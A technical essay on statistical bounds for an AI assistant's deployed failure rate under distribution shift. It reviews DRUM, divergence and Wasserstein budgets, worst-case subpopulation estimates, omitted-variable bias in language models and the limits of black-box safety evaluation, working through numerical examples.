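Li and colleagues add a correction based on the US patients' actual outcomes. It works by constructing an artificial outcome F for every patient in the pooled data:

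- for each of the n source patients, F = w(x,u) · (Y − estimated f(x,u))
- for each of the N target patients, F = (n/N) · the robust forecast.

The density ratio w compares the worst-case distribution with the source data. A classifier estimates it by learning to tell real source patients from generated ones. A final network predicts F from X. The procedure divides the data into three parts and rotates their roles to avoid checking a model against the patients it learned from.

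If the estimate of f is slightly too high, the target patients' values of F are too high and the source patients' values are too low. The factor n/N makes the two errors cancel in the overall average, as long as the density ratio is right and the generator stays fixed. This property is called Neyman orthogonality.

As printed, the correction also shrinks the forecasts. If the estimate of f is accurate, the source patients' values of F average about zero. Where the two populations have the same mix of observed covariates, a fraction N/(n + N) of the pooled patients come from the target, and their values of F are n/N times the robust forecast. Predicting F from X therefore gives only n/(n + N) times that forecast. This factor is 0.62 with n = 9,755 US patients and all N = 5,933 Singapore patients, and closer to 1 if fewer Singapore patients enter the regression.

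The shrinkage is also uneven. About 43% of the US patients but only 17% of those in Singapore had a shockable heart rhythm, meaning one that responds to a defibrillator. If rhythm were the only observed covariate, the formula would multiply the forecasts by 0.32 for patients with a shockable rhythm and by 0.77 for the others. Since patients with a shockable rhythm usually have better prospects, this would narrow or even reverse differences that the model should preserve. Code that rescales the final result would avoid the problem.

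### Simulated shifts

In simulations, researchers can generate the missing covariates and shift them deliberately. Li and colleagues generated 5,000 source cases and 1,000 target cases with 15 observed covariates. Five missing covariates depended on the observed ones linearly in the first setting and nonlinearly in the second. In the third, they varied the number of missing covariates from three to ten. For each setting, they created 500 test sets, altering the relationship between missing and observed covariates in random directions. They repeated the whole procedure ten times.

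The comparison included ten baselines. One was an ordinary network trained on X alone, and another applied standard DRO to the same prediction problem. Two reweighted the source cases to match the target's observed covariates. The other six imputed the target outcomes with one of three methods and then trained on the combined data, with or without DRO.

DRUM had lower average and worst-case errors than the baselines in the first two settings, and the bias correction reduced its errors further. In the third setting, the ordinary and reweighted baselines had worst-case errors more than five times the variance of the source outcomes for several numbers of missing covariates. These results support the idea that correcting for a change in X does little to correct for a change in U given X.

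These results are weaker evidence about the worst case itself, because the tests take it to be the largest error among 500 random shifts, and a deliberate search of the ambiguity set could find a larger one. The strongest imputation baseline filled in a mean outcome and trained with DRO. Filling in a mean pulls forecasts toward a constant, so some of the advantage in these tests may come from making less extreme forecasts.

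### From the United States to Asia

The clinical data are a harder test, because nobody controlled the shift. Good outcomes occurred in 19.3% of the US patients but only 3.1% of those in Singapore, 3.4% in Japan and 4.2% in Korea.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen patient with a good outcome than to one with a poor outcome. A model that ranks patients at random scores 0.5.

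| | Singapore | Japan | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, DRUM | 0.0320 | 0.0315 | 0.0359 |
| Brier score, best baseline | 0.0437 | 0.0319 | 0.0363 |
| AUROC, ordinary network on X | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.909 |
| AUROC, DRUM before bias correction | 0.838 | 0.816 | 0.911 |
| AUROC, DRUM | 0.777 | 0.769 | 0.853 |

DRUM's Brier score was clearly better than the best baseline's in Singapore and nearly level with it in the other two countries. Its advantage in calibration was larger. Expected calibration error is the average gap between forecast and actual rates of good outcomes, measured across patients grouped by forecast. DRUM's error was at least 45% lower than the best baseline's in every country. The ordinary network forecast far too many good outcomes.

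DRUM ranked patients less well than the ordinary network did, and in Japan and Korea their 95% intervals do not overlap. In the table, the uncorrected version ranks patients about as well as the ordinary network, so the whole loss comes from the bias correction. Uneven shrinkage of the kind described above is one possible explanation.

Li and colleagues defend the trade by arguing that doctors often act on absolute risk. A forecast of 15 to 20% can mislead them if the true rate is 3 to 5%, even if the model ranks patients well. Li and colleagues also report that DRUM remains competitive on several classification measures when the cutoff for a positive forecast is 3% or 5%. This is a reasonable defence of calibration as a goal, but there may be easier ways to achieve it.

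### A constant forecast as a benchmark

The simplest comparison is a forecast that gives every patient the local rate of good outcomes, p. A share p of patients then have a squared error of (1 − p)², and the rest have a squared error of p². The Brier score is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

In the Singapore patients used for evaluation, p is about 0.033, slightly above the 0.031 for the full cohort. It can be read off from a baseline that flagged every patient as a likely good outcome and was right about 3.3% of them. The constant forecast would score:

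- 0.033 × 0.967 = 0.032 in Singapore
- 0.0345 × 0.9655 = 0.033 in Japan
- 0.0417 × 0.9583 = 0.040 in Korea.

In Singapore, where DRUM has its largest advantage over the baselines, it does no better on this measure than a constant prediction. It beats the constant by about 5% in Japan and 10% in Korea, but the best baselines beat it by about 4% and 9%. The constant would also have no calibration error if all patients fell into one group. DRUM is still more useful for deciding whom to treat first, because the constant would have an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

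Calculating p for the constant forecast requires local outcomes, which DRUM's training does not use. A forecast of zero for everyone needs no data, and its Brier score is p, which is 0.033 in Singapore. That is far better than the best baseline's 0.0437 and only slightly worse than DRUM's 0.0320. In this population, a good Brier score mostly reflects low forecasts.

DRUM's objective favours low forecasts for reasons unrelated to Singapore. If good outcomes had been more common there than in the United States, DRUM would still have lowered its forecasts, and calibration would probably have suffered. The three target populations all had similarly low rates of good outcomes, so the results cannot show how the method performs when the target population has a higher rate than the United States.

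Li and colleagues also used local outcomes to choose the budget. They tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and selected 0.3 using a group of Singapore patients with known outcomes. They did not use outcomes from Japan or Korea in the selection, so those comparisons are a fairer test. The Brier advantage there is only 0.0004. A hospital with enough outcomes to choose a budget could also use them to estimate p.

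It could then recalibrate the ordinary network, for example by dividing every patient's odds of a good outcome by the same number. This lowers the forecasts without changing the ranking, so the AUROC in Singapore would stay at 0.838. *Multicenter validation and updating of the ELDER-ICU model*, which studied a model for predicting deaths among older intensive care patients, compared recalibration with further training and full retraining across 12 international centres. A recalibrated network would have been a tougher comparison for DRUM than any of the ten baselines.

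Li and colleagues attribute the lower rate of good outcomes to bystander response, ambulance dispatch times and care after the arrest, and consider the difference consistent with conditional stability. The first two causes fit that assumption fairly well, because X and U include bystander CPR and response time. Hospital care after the arrest does not fit, since if patients with the same X and U receive different treatment in hospital, f itself differs between countries, and no distribution of the missing covariates can fully account for that.

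They consider it plausible that f is stable, and cite earlier work on cardiac arrest. Duke-NUS Medical School (2026) describes a study of this kind, in which researchers adapted a pre-trained model to predict recovery in a hospital setting with limited resources. Successful adaptation shows that a model can be made to work in a new place, but not whether the relationship between covariates and outcomes was already the same there.

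### What carries over to AI evaluation

DRUM builds a new predictor, whereas an evaluator usually wants to bound the performance of an existing system. In the customer-service example, DRUM's forecast was 5%, but the worst-case failure rate was 17.5% from the same data and ambiguity set. Reporting DRUM's output as a safety bound would therefore understate the worst-case failure rate.

An evaluator could still reuse most of the method. The outcome model would predict whether the assistant fails on task x in context u, and the generator would produce contexts within the budget. Training would maximise the average predicted failure rate instead of minimising the average squared forecast. In the example, the generator would raise the share of history-dependent cases to 25%, which gives a failure rate of 17.5%. The evaluator would need to check that the search had come close to the true maximum,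 because an incomplete search would understate the worst-case failure rate.

The current generator also assumes continuous covariates, but much of the context around an AI system is categorical, such as which tools the user has connected. Li and colleagues suggest smooth approximations for such variables but leave them to future work. If the list of categories is manageable, an evaluator can avoid the generator and use the formulas for a finite set of contexts.

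A more basic difference is in the source data. The US registry contains both the ambulance measurements and the outcomes for the same patients, which makes it possible to estimate f. An evaluator has equivalent data only if the tests vary the context and record it. If the tests use blank accounts, a generator could produce customer histories, but the evaluator would have no data on how often the assistant fails with them.

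## When tests vary the context but do not record it

Suppose the company's test customers do have histories, but nobody recorded which test cases depend on them. The evaluator then sees only the overall failure rate of 10%, not the separate rates of 55% and 5%. If there is a limit on how far the mix of contexts can shift, the evaluator can still compute a worst-case bound from the recorded outcomes, because the mix of outcomes can shift no further than the mix of contexts.

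### From contexts to outcomes

Take a single task x. As before, w(u) is the density ratio of context u, here given that task. Let v(y) be the density ratio of outcome y, so that v(1) is the deployed failure rate on the task divided by the test failure rate. Under conditional stability, P(y|x,u) is the same in deployment as in the tests, which gives

v(y) = Σ P(u|x) · w(u) · P(y|x,u) / P(y|x), summed over contexts.

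By Bayes' rule, P(u|x) · P(y|x,u) / P(y|x) equals P(u|x,y), the share of test cases with outcome y that had context u. The formula becomes

v(y) = Σ P(u|x,y) · w(u).

An outcome's density ratio is therefore an average of the density ratios of the contexts in which it occurred. In the example, 10% of all tests fail and 5.5% of all tests are history-dependent failures, so 55% of failures are history-dependent. History-dependent cases are 2.5 times as common in deployment as in testing, and other cases are 0.83 times as common. Failures are therefore 0.55 × 2.5 + 0.45 × 0.83 = 1.75 times as common in deployment, which gives the same 17.5% failure rate as before.

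Without labels the evaluator cannot compute this average, but the fact that it is an average already limits the shift. Chi-squared and KL are both averages of a convex function φ of the density ratio, and a convex function of an average never exceeds the average of the function (Jensen's inequality). So

φ(v(y)) ≤ Σ P(u|x,y) · φ(w(u)).

Averaging both sides over the test outcomes gives the divergence between outcome distributions on the left and between context distributions on the right. Any budget that holds for contexts given the task therefore also holds for outcomes given the task. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which putting two distributions through the same process cannot increase the divergence between them.

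*Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models* (Jin, Ren and Zhou, 2022) applies this step to medical and social data in which an unmeasured trait affects both who receives a treatment and how they fare. Treated people correspond to the tests and untreated people to deployment. The mix of observed covariates is known in both groups, as it is in an evaluation with readable requests, so the budget covers only the outcomes given those covariates.

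The argument also works for total variation, and it is simpler for a density-ratio cap, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues relied on this fact in 1959 to defend the link between smoking and lung cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that a gene might cause both, and they replied that the gene would then have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which was hard to believe.

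Wasserstein and energy distances are harder to use here. A small change in context can turn a success into a failure, so the evaluator would also need to know how quickly the failure rate changes with distance.

### The cost of missing labels

Once the budget applies to outcomes, the only unknown for a single kind of request is the deployed failure rate. The chi-squared formula is the same as before, except that it uses the variance of the outcomes themselves, 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, instead of the variance of failure rates across contexts, 0.0225. With a budget of 0.25, the bound is

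10% + √(0.25 × 0.09) = 25%.

Failing to record the context has raised the bound by 7.5 percentage points. More analysis of the same data cannot lower the bound, because an assistant that failed every history-dependent case and no others would also fail 10% of the tests. If those cases made up 25% of deployed use, that assistant would fail 25% of the time.

The matching budgets from earlier (a density-ratio cap of 2.5, a KL divergence of 0.092 nats and a total variation of 0.15) also each give a worst-case failure rate of 25%. The results are the same because failures and history-dependent cases each happen to make up 10% of the tests.

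Jin and colleagues warn that their bounds can be looser than necessary, because they assume the divergence is limited in both directions but use only one of the limits. Adding a second limit of 0.25 would not tighten the bound here, because the worst case has a chi-squared divergence of 0.12 in the other direction and would still be allowed.

Recording the context does not always change the bounds. In the earlier example with refunds and opening hours, the assistant failed exactly when a colleague had made the customer a promise. Because the context determined the outcome, the bounds stay at 20% for separate budgets and 24% for averaged budgets even if nobody records the promises.

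Sampling error affects this bound more than it affects the test score alone because, below 50%, a higher failure rate also means a higher variance. With 1,000 tests, the 95% interval for the failure rate has an upper limit of 11.9%, and using that figure in the formula gives a bound of about 28%.

An evaluator could also set limits on the outcomes directly, without considering the contexts. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, do this for credit scores, where a lender observes defaults only among people who took out a loan. They limit how much the default rate may differ between those people and other applicants with the same recorded characteristics. One reason they give is that it can be hard to judge how hidden factors influenced past decisions.

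A direct limit on outcomes also does not require conditional stability. When real histories are longer than those in the tests, the deployed failure rate is 19.5%, which exceeds the 17.5% bound. The chi-squared divergence between the test outcomes and these deployed outcomes is about 0.10. If the company can defend a limit of 0.25 on this divergence, the resulting bound of 25% covers this case. This limit is harder to defend, though, because it has to allow for every reason the assistant might do worse.

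### How much of the outcome context explains

The evaluator may know roughly how much context matters without knowing which cases had which context, a useful middle ground between full labels and no labels.

For a single kind of request, write r for the failure rate in a given context and p for the overall test failure rate. The deployed failure rate exceeds p by

E_P[(w − 1) · (r − p)].

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the average of (w − 1)² times the standard deviation of r. The first factor is at most √ρ. The second depends on R², the share of the variance in outcomes that context explains, since the variance of r is R² · p(1 − p). The bound is therefore

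p + √(ρ · R² · p(1 − p)).

In the example, context explains 0.0225 of a total variance of 0.09, so R² is 0.25. With a budget of 0.25, this restores the original bound of 17.5% without the evaluator having to label any cases.

| Share of outcome variance explained by context | Bound on the deployed failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 13.4% |
| 0.25 | 17.5% |
| 0.50 | 20.6% |
| 1 | 25% |

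Even if context explains only a small share of the variance in outcomes, the margin is noticeable because it depends on the square root of that share. With several kinds of request, the formula uses the variance of outcomes within each kind and the share of that variance that context explains.

Information theory has a more general version in *strong data processing inequalities*, which describe how much a process shrinks a divergence. *Strong data processing inequalities and Φ-Sobolev inequalities for discrete channels* (2014) shows that a process multiplies a chi-squared divergence by at most the square of the maximal correlation. The maximal correlation is the highest correlation between any function of the input and any function of the output. For a yes-or-no outcome, its square is R², so if R² is 0.25, a context budget of 0.25 becomes an outcome budget of 0.0625.

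The same discount is not safe for other divergences. *On Data-Processing and Majorization Inequalities for f-Divergences with Applications* (2019) includes the result that no divergence in a broad class is guaranteed to shrink by more than chi-squared. Cutting the KL budget of 0.092 nats to a quarter would give a bound of 17.0%, half a percentage point below the true worst case.

The evaluator can estimate R² by running each test case twice with the same hidden context. For example, both runs could use the same full account for the simulated customer, even though nobody has classified it. If context made no difference, both runs would fail in 10% × 10% = 1% of cases. In the example, both fail in 3.25% of cases because failures cluster in the history-dependent ones. Dividing the excess of 2.25 points by the variance of 9 points (10% × 90%) gives an R² of 0.25.

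This estimate is conservative because it counts everything that stays fixed between the two runs, including details unrelated to history. For an assistant that always gives the same answer to the same case, the estimate equals 1 and the bound goes back to 25%. The estimate is also rough in small samples, since a test suite of 1,000 cases would have only about 33 double failures.

### The worst subpopulation of the tests

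Another approach estimates how badly a system performs on the worst part of its own test data. Assuming that deployment resembles some subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the tests is equivalent to capping the density ratio at 1/α. The earlier cap of 2.5 therefore corresponds to α = 0.4.

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, developed this idea for training models. They treat the data as a mixture of unknown groups and minimise the loss on the worst group above a minimum size. Their main concern is to distinguish cases that turned out badly from cases that could be expected to. In one illustration, 15% of the data belongs to a minority group that an ordinary model fits poorly, while the majority's outcomes are very noisy. Taking the worst case over inputs and outcomes together selects members of the majority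 whose outcomes happened to be bad, whereas taking it over inputs alone selects the minority.

This assumes that outcomes given the inputs are the same in every group, which fails when groups differ in some hidden context. Duchi and colleagues add a limit δ on how much the hidden variable can change the expected loss for any input. If no context moved the assistant's failure rate by more than 5 points from the average for the request, the deployed rate could not exceed 15%, however much the mix of contexts changed. In the running example, history moves the rate by 45 points, so δ alone gives a bound of 55%, which is too loose to be useful. The explained share gives a tighter bound because such a large effect applies to only a tenth of the tests.

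Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, adapted the approach to evaluate a finished model. The evaluator chooses a set of attributes Z that may define a subpopulation and estimates the conditional risk μ(Z), the expected loss for cases with those attributes. The worst subpopulation of size α consists of the cases with the highest μ(Z), so the worst-case loss is an average over the upper tail:

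W_α = the minimum, over η, of η + E_P[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)]/α.

The choice of Z largely decides the answer. For the assistant, with α = 0.4 and one kind of request, there are three possibilities.

| Attributes in Z | Worst 40% of the tests | Worst failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Any 40%, since all have the same expected rate | 10% |
| The request and a history label | All history-dependent cases, plus others | 17.5% |
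| The request and the outcome | All failures, plus successes | 25% |

The middle row requires the label that the company did not record. An evaluator who uses the request alone assumes that the mix of contexts behind each request never changes. Adding the outcome is the most conservative choice, as Li, Namkoong and Xia note, and it gives the same bound as the data-processing argument.

#### Estimating the tail

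An evaluator observes whether the assistant failed a case, never the expected failure rate for cases like it. Li, Namkoong and Xia first train a model to predict the loss from Z. Simply averaging the highest predictions would carry that model's errors into the result, so they add a correction:

(1/α) × the average of (actual loss − predicted loss), counting only cases in the predicted worst group and entering zero for the rest.

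Suppose the history labels are available but the model predicts failure rates of 50% and 6% instead of 55% and 5%. The worst 40% of tests consists of the 10% that depend on history, where the prediction is 5 points too low, and another 30% where it is 1 point too high. The uncorrected tail average is therefore 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 6% = 17.0%. The correction adds 2.5 × (0.10 × 5 − 0.30 × 1) = 0.5 points, which brings the estimate back to 17.5%.

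Like DRUM, the procedure uses separate parts of the data to train the model and to compute the corrected estimate. It rotates their roles and averages the results.

Li, Namkoong and Xia prove that ordinary confidence intervals for this estimate become accurate as the sample grows, even if the risk model improves more slowly than the usual square-root rate. The proof requires the expected losses to be spread smoothly around the cutoff for the worst group. A single yes-or-no label violates this condition because it creates only two groups, but an evaluator can then estimate each group's failure rate separately.

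A second guarantee applies to finite samples. It allows any number of attributes, as long as the risk model predicts the loss well on new cases. It multiplies the model's prediction error by 2/α, where α is the fraction of cases in the worst-case subpopulation. The multiplier is 5 for the worst 40% of cases and 40 for the worst 5%, so results for small subpopulations need a much more accurate risk model.

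The evaluator can also set an acceptable loss and find the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst case stays within it. If the company tolerates a 20% failure rate, history labels let it conclude that every subpopulation making up at least a third of the tests meets that limit. Without the labels, it can conclude this only for subpopulations making up at least half.

#### Satellite images from later years

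To test the method, Li, Namkoong and Xia compared four models that classify land use in satellite images. All four correctly classified about 60% of 11,483 validation images from 2013 or earlier. Three were networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, built on a model pre-trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. The loss is cross-entropy, which is high when a model assigns the correct category a low probability.

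| Model | Loss on earlier images | Loss on 2016–2018 images | Loss on 2016–2018 images from Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 |

DenseNet IRM had a lower average loss than CLIP WiSE-FT on the earlier images. CLIP WiSE-FT had the lower estimated worst-case loss across subpopulations defined by the images' metadata, and its lead grew as the subpopulations got smaller. On the later images, CLIP WiSE-FT did have the lowest loss. Its advantage over DenseNet IRM was slight overall but large in Africa, where it also classified 38% of images correctly, compared with 31% for DenseNet IRM.

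The comparison is encouraging evidence that the method can rank models before the shift happens. It is weaker evidence for the bound, since it covers four models and one shift, and the ranking can be correct even if later losses exceed the estimated worst case. The researchers also included CLIP WiSE-FT because earlier work had found it robust.

A second application used records of 4,788 patients to predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Linear regression did about as well as three other models on the worst subpopulations of every size tested. All four did badly on the smallest ones, with losses up to six times the average. Both applications used recorded attributes, so neither shows how the method would do with unrecorded context.

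### Omitted variables in language models

Economists have long studied the bias caused by leaving a relevant variable out of an analysis. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) showed that an analyst can bound this bias, even with flexible machine-learning models, by judging the most the omitted variables could explain. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) applied the result to language models.

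They count information as omitted if it lies outside the text, such as who wrote it, or if it is in the text but gets lost when software reduces the text to a list of numbers. An evaluator who adjusts for a change in requests usually works with such numbers, so even a fully logged request can contain unobserved context.

The starting point is an estimate from observed data alone, which they call "short". It reweights the test cases to match the deployed texts and combines this with a model that predicts the loss. The "long" estimate would use all the relevant variables, and nobody can compute it. The two differ by at most

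correlation × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

The billing and delivery example illustrates the factors. Billing requests make up half of the tests and three quarters of deployment, and history is more common in deployment than in the tests for both kinds of request.

| Factor | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| σ² | Outcome variance that the request leaves unexplained | 0.089 |
| ν² | Average squared density ratio of the requests | 1.25 |
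| C_Y² | Share of σ² that the omitted context explains | 0.24 |
| C_D² | Proportional rise in the average squared density ratio when context is included | 0.14 |
| Correlation | How closely the contexts that become more common match those with more failures | At most 1 |

The evaluator can estimate σ² and ν² from the data but has to make assumptions about the correlation, C_Y² and C_D². The short estimate, which corrects only for the new mix of requests, is 11.5%. Setting the correlation to 1 gives a margin of 6.2 points and a bound of 17.7%, just above the 17.5% that results from the shift in requests and contexts. With one kind of request, ν² is 1, C_D² is the chi-squared budget and C_Y² is the explained share, so the formula reduces to the explained-variance bound.

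Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael define the correlation factor as a squared correlation, but the inequality requires the correlation itself. Squaring a value below 1 would make the margin too small. Their formula for the worst case also adds the margin to the long estimate, but an evaluator has to add it to the short estimate, which is the one they can compute from the data.

#### From MATH to MATH-Perturb

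Their main evaluation used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and competition problems from the MATH benchmark. The new conditions came from *MATH-Perturb* (2025), which alters MATH problems. Its simple perturbations leave the solution method intact, while its hard ones keep the wording similar but change the problem so that the original method no longer works.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael treated MATH as the tests and each altered set as deployment. They adjusted for observed differences in the standard way, using several text models, from simple word lists to GPT-4.1 itself. The adjusted estimate was too optimistic for both sets, more so for the hard problems. The worst-case bound reached GPT-4.1's true performance only after they raised the assumed strength of the omitted variables, which is the product of the correlation, C_Y and C_D.

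The strength needed was much greater for the hard problems, as expected if the text models captured changes in wording but missed changes in logic. Most of the models gave estimates of ν² close to 1 for the hard set, indicating almost no difference from MATH. GPT-4.1 detected a much larger difference and needed less allowance for omitted variables. The word list Empath gave a large negative estimate of ν², even though an average of squares cannot be negative. The researchers suggest that this may reflect a severe lack of overlap.

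These results do not show that the bound would have predicted GPT-4.1's performance. The researchers knew the correct answers to the altered problems and increased the strength until the bound matched the true score. Some strength will produce a match for any score worse than the short estimate. If the company learned that its assistant fails 17.5% of the time in deployment, it could divide the 6-point shortfall by σν, which is 0.33, and report a strength of 0.18. The bound would then match the failure rate, and a different strength would have matched a rate of 14% or 30%.

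The fitted strength measures how much an adjustment missed, which is useful for comparing text models after the fact. An evaluator without deployment outcomes has to get the strength another way, and Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael suggest estimating it from known variables.

Their training experiments give some idea of how much it can vary. They trained models to minimise the worst-case loss at different assumed strengths and tested them on new data. One task was to predict how positive a sentence sounds to readers, and the new sentences came from writers who intended to sound less positive. Performance on this task was best at a strength of about 0.8. The other task was to detect hate speech on a different social media site, and performance was best at about 0.06. In both cases a higher strength eventually made the model worse. A default value would be hard to defend when the best strength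 differs thirteenfold between two fairly ordinary text tasks.

The mathematics test may also violate the overlap condition. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 expecting that it had seen the MATH problems in training but not the altered ones. If so, the relevant context is whether a problem appeared in the training data, which is true of every test problem and no deployment problem. The density ratio for new problems is then infinite, and so is C_D. A finite strength can still be fitted to the observed score, but it no longer describes the shift that caused that score.

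## When the deployment context never occurs in the tests

Suppose the company gives every test customer a blank account. The tests then show a failure rate of 5%, although the true deployed rate is still 17.5%.

Even careful testing can omit the deployment context. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow. A buyer in a snowy region uses it in snow on nearly every trip.

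### Two worlds with identical test results

In one possible world, A, the assistant fails 5% of cases, whether or not the customer has a history. In another, B, it fails 5% of cases with blank accounts and 55% of cases that depend on history. History matters in 25% of deployment cases in both worlds, so the deployed failure rate is 5% in world A and 17.5% in world B.

With a blank account, the assistant behaves the same way in both worlds, whatever the request. Tests on blank accounts therefore have the same distribution of results in both worlds, however many the company runs. This is true even if the company chooses each new request based on earlier answers.

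Any estimate of the deployed rate must therefore be off by at least 6.25 percentage points on average in at least one of the two worlds. Whatever number the company reports, its distances from 5% and 17.5% add up to at least 12.5 points, and the report has the same distribution in both worlds. Confidence intervals have the same problem. A 95% interval that is valid in both worlds must contain 5% at least 95% of the time, and also 17.5% at least 95% of the time. It must then contain both at least 90% of the time, and whenever it does, it is at least 12.5 points wide, however many tests the company runs.

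Srivastava proves a more general result. Suppose some condition occurs in at least a share δ of deployment and at most a share ε of tests, and changes the average loss by L. For any estimate based on m random tests, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m.

If the condition never occurs in the tests, ε is 0 and the last factor is 1 for every m. The assistant's numbers then give a minimum error of 3.1 points, half the figure above, because the general proof is looser. If the condition occurs in one test in a thousand, the evaluator needs about 3,000 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

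These are worst-case results, and Srivastava cautions that they don't show that typical models have such hidden conditions. World B may well be unlikely for a particular assistant, but the reason for thinking so has to come from outside the tests, such as from experience with similar products. Srivastava also finds that probes that read a model's internal state can overcome the problem, but they require a sample of deployment inputs, which an evaluator doesn't have when the context isn't logged.

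Social scientists face the same difficulty when they apply an experiment's results to a wider population. *Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) discusses a trial of cash grants in northern Uganda. Everyone in the trial had completed a grant application and passed a screening, while the wider population includes many people who would never have applied. Reweighting the participants to match the region on traits such as age and education lowers the estimated effect on vocational training from 337 hours to 207. Reweighting can't correct for initiative, even if initiative were measured perfectly, because the trial includes nobody who has little of it.

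Reweighting blank-account tests to match the deployed requests has the same limitation. Some researchers respond by restricting their conclusion to the people the experiment represents. Huang points out that this changes the question. The company could truthfully report a 5% failure rate for customers without relevant history, but it wanted to know the rate for all customers.

### Budgets that leave the new context out

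A deviation budget centred on the tests may not help, and some budgets hide the problem. Density-ratio caps, chi-squared budgets and KL budgets exclude any context that the tests lack. Because the tests contain only blank accounts, the only mix left in the ambiguity set is 100% blank accounts, and the worst-case failure rate is the 5% rate for those accounts.

With only one context, the variance in the chi-squared formula is zero, so raising the budget from 0.25 to 1,000 leaves the bound at 5%. An evaluator could easily mistake this for evidence that the assistant is very robust. The calculation produces no error message, even though the bound is 12.5 points too low.

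Applying the budget to outcomes instead does produce a margin, since the tests contain both successes and failures. A chi-squared budget of 0.25 gives

5% + √(0.25 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 15.9%,

which is still below the true rate. Covering 17.5% takes a budget of about 0.33. The argument that carried a budget from contexts to outcomes no longer applies, because the divergence between the contexts is infinite. The evaluator would have to defend a limit on outcomes directly, and the tests offer no help in choosing one.

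Whether a divergence stays finite when deployment includes new context depends on how fast its function φ grows. New context with a small probability contributes that probability times the limit of φ(w)/w as w goes to infinity. Kuhn and colleagues list this limit for the common divergences. It is infinite for chi-squared and KL, but finite for total variation and for reversed KL, which swaps the test and deployment distributions. For an assistant tested only on blank accounts, moving 25% of use to new context gives a total variation of 0.25 and a reversed KL of −log(0.75) = 0.288 nats.

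These divergences do not distinguish mild departures from extreme ones. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, point out that a reversed KL budget limits how much probability can move, but not how far. Moving probability to a customer with one earlier message uses as much of the budget as moving the same amount to a customer in the middle of a lawsuit.

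Ordinary KL divergence also ignores how far apart outcomes are. Gao and Kleywegt illustrate this by comparing the distribution of grey levels in a low-contrast photograph with those in the true original and in a version too dark to show much detail. The KL divergence is 5.05 for the original and 2.33 for the dark version, so any KL limit large enough to include the original also includes the dark version. The Wasserstein distance is 30.7 for the original and 84.0 for the dark version, so the original is closer by that measure.

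### Distance times sensitivity

Wasserstein budgets take distance into account. They also admit new context, which Kido considers their crucial advantage over divergences.

Take one kind of request. Let d(u,v) be the distance between contexts u and v, and suppose the failure rate never changes by more than L per unit of distance:

|r(u) − r(v)| ≤ L · d(u,v).

Mathematicians call the smallest such L the Lipschitz constant. The bound then takes three steps:

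1. Match the deployment cases to test cases so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. That average is the Wasserstein distance W.
2. Within each pair, the failure rate in the deployment context exceeds the rate in the test context by at most L times the distance between them.
3. Averaging over all pairs gives a deployed failure rate of at most the test failure rate plus L · W.

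Meza (2026) proves this in *Partial Identification under Imperfect Measurement* for averages of any quantity with a known Lipschitz constant. If the company codes history as 0 or 1, W is 0.25 and L is 50 points, so the bound is 5% + 0.25 × 50 = 17.5%. If it instead counts earlier messages and every relevant history has 20 of them, W is 5 messages and L is 2.5 points per message, so the bound is again 17.5%.

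The company can't estimate W or L from its tests. W depends on the accounts of real customers, which aren't logged. L describes how the failure rate changes from one context to another, so estimating it requires tests in at least two contexts, and all of the company's tests have the same one.

Even tests with some variety would not determine L. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that the Lipschitz constant is the steepest change anywhere, so an analyst who has not sampled every possible input can only estimate a lower limit for it. The steepest change may lie among the inputs that were not sampled.

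Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, study how to predict the results of a new decision rule from records of an old one that never took some of the actions the new rule would take. They estimate the part of the answer that the records cover and use an assumed L to bound the rest. In an experiment built from a yeast dataset, they checked whether a fitted outcome model was consistent with each assumed L. L = 2 passed this check in 99.5% of runs with 5,000 observations, but in only 10.6% of runs with 10,000.

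More data can therefore show that a value of L is too small, but not that it is large enough. In the same experiment, L = 5 always passed, but it allowed any change in the outcome when one input differed by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company can't even check whether L is too small, because its test accounts are all blank and so no two test cases differ in context.

Energy distance also limits only how often the untested context occurs in deployment. If history is coded as 0 or 1, a squared energy distance of 0.125 means that this context makes up at most 25% of deployment cases. The performance bound still depends on the failure rate in those cases, which the tests don't measure.

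### The bound that survives

One bound needs no distance and no Lipschitz constant. Let e be the largest share of deployment that the new context could make up. If its actual share is s and the assistant fails a fraction f of those cases, the deployed failure rate is

(1 − s) × 5% + s × f.

This is highest when s equals e and f is 100%, so the deployed failure rate is at most

e + (1 − e) × 5%.

For e = 25%, the bound is 28.75%. No smaller bound is valid without further assumptions, because an assistant that failed every history-dependent case would produce the same test results. The last column of the table shows what the company would gain if it could justify believing that the assistant fails at most half of the new cases.

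| Largest share of new context | Bound if every new case could fail | Bound if at most half could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
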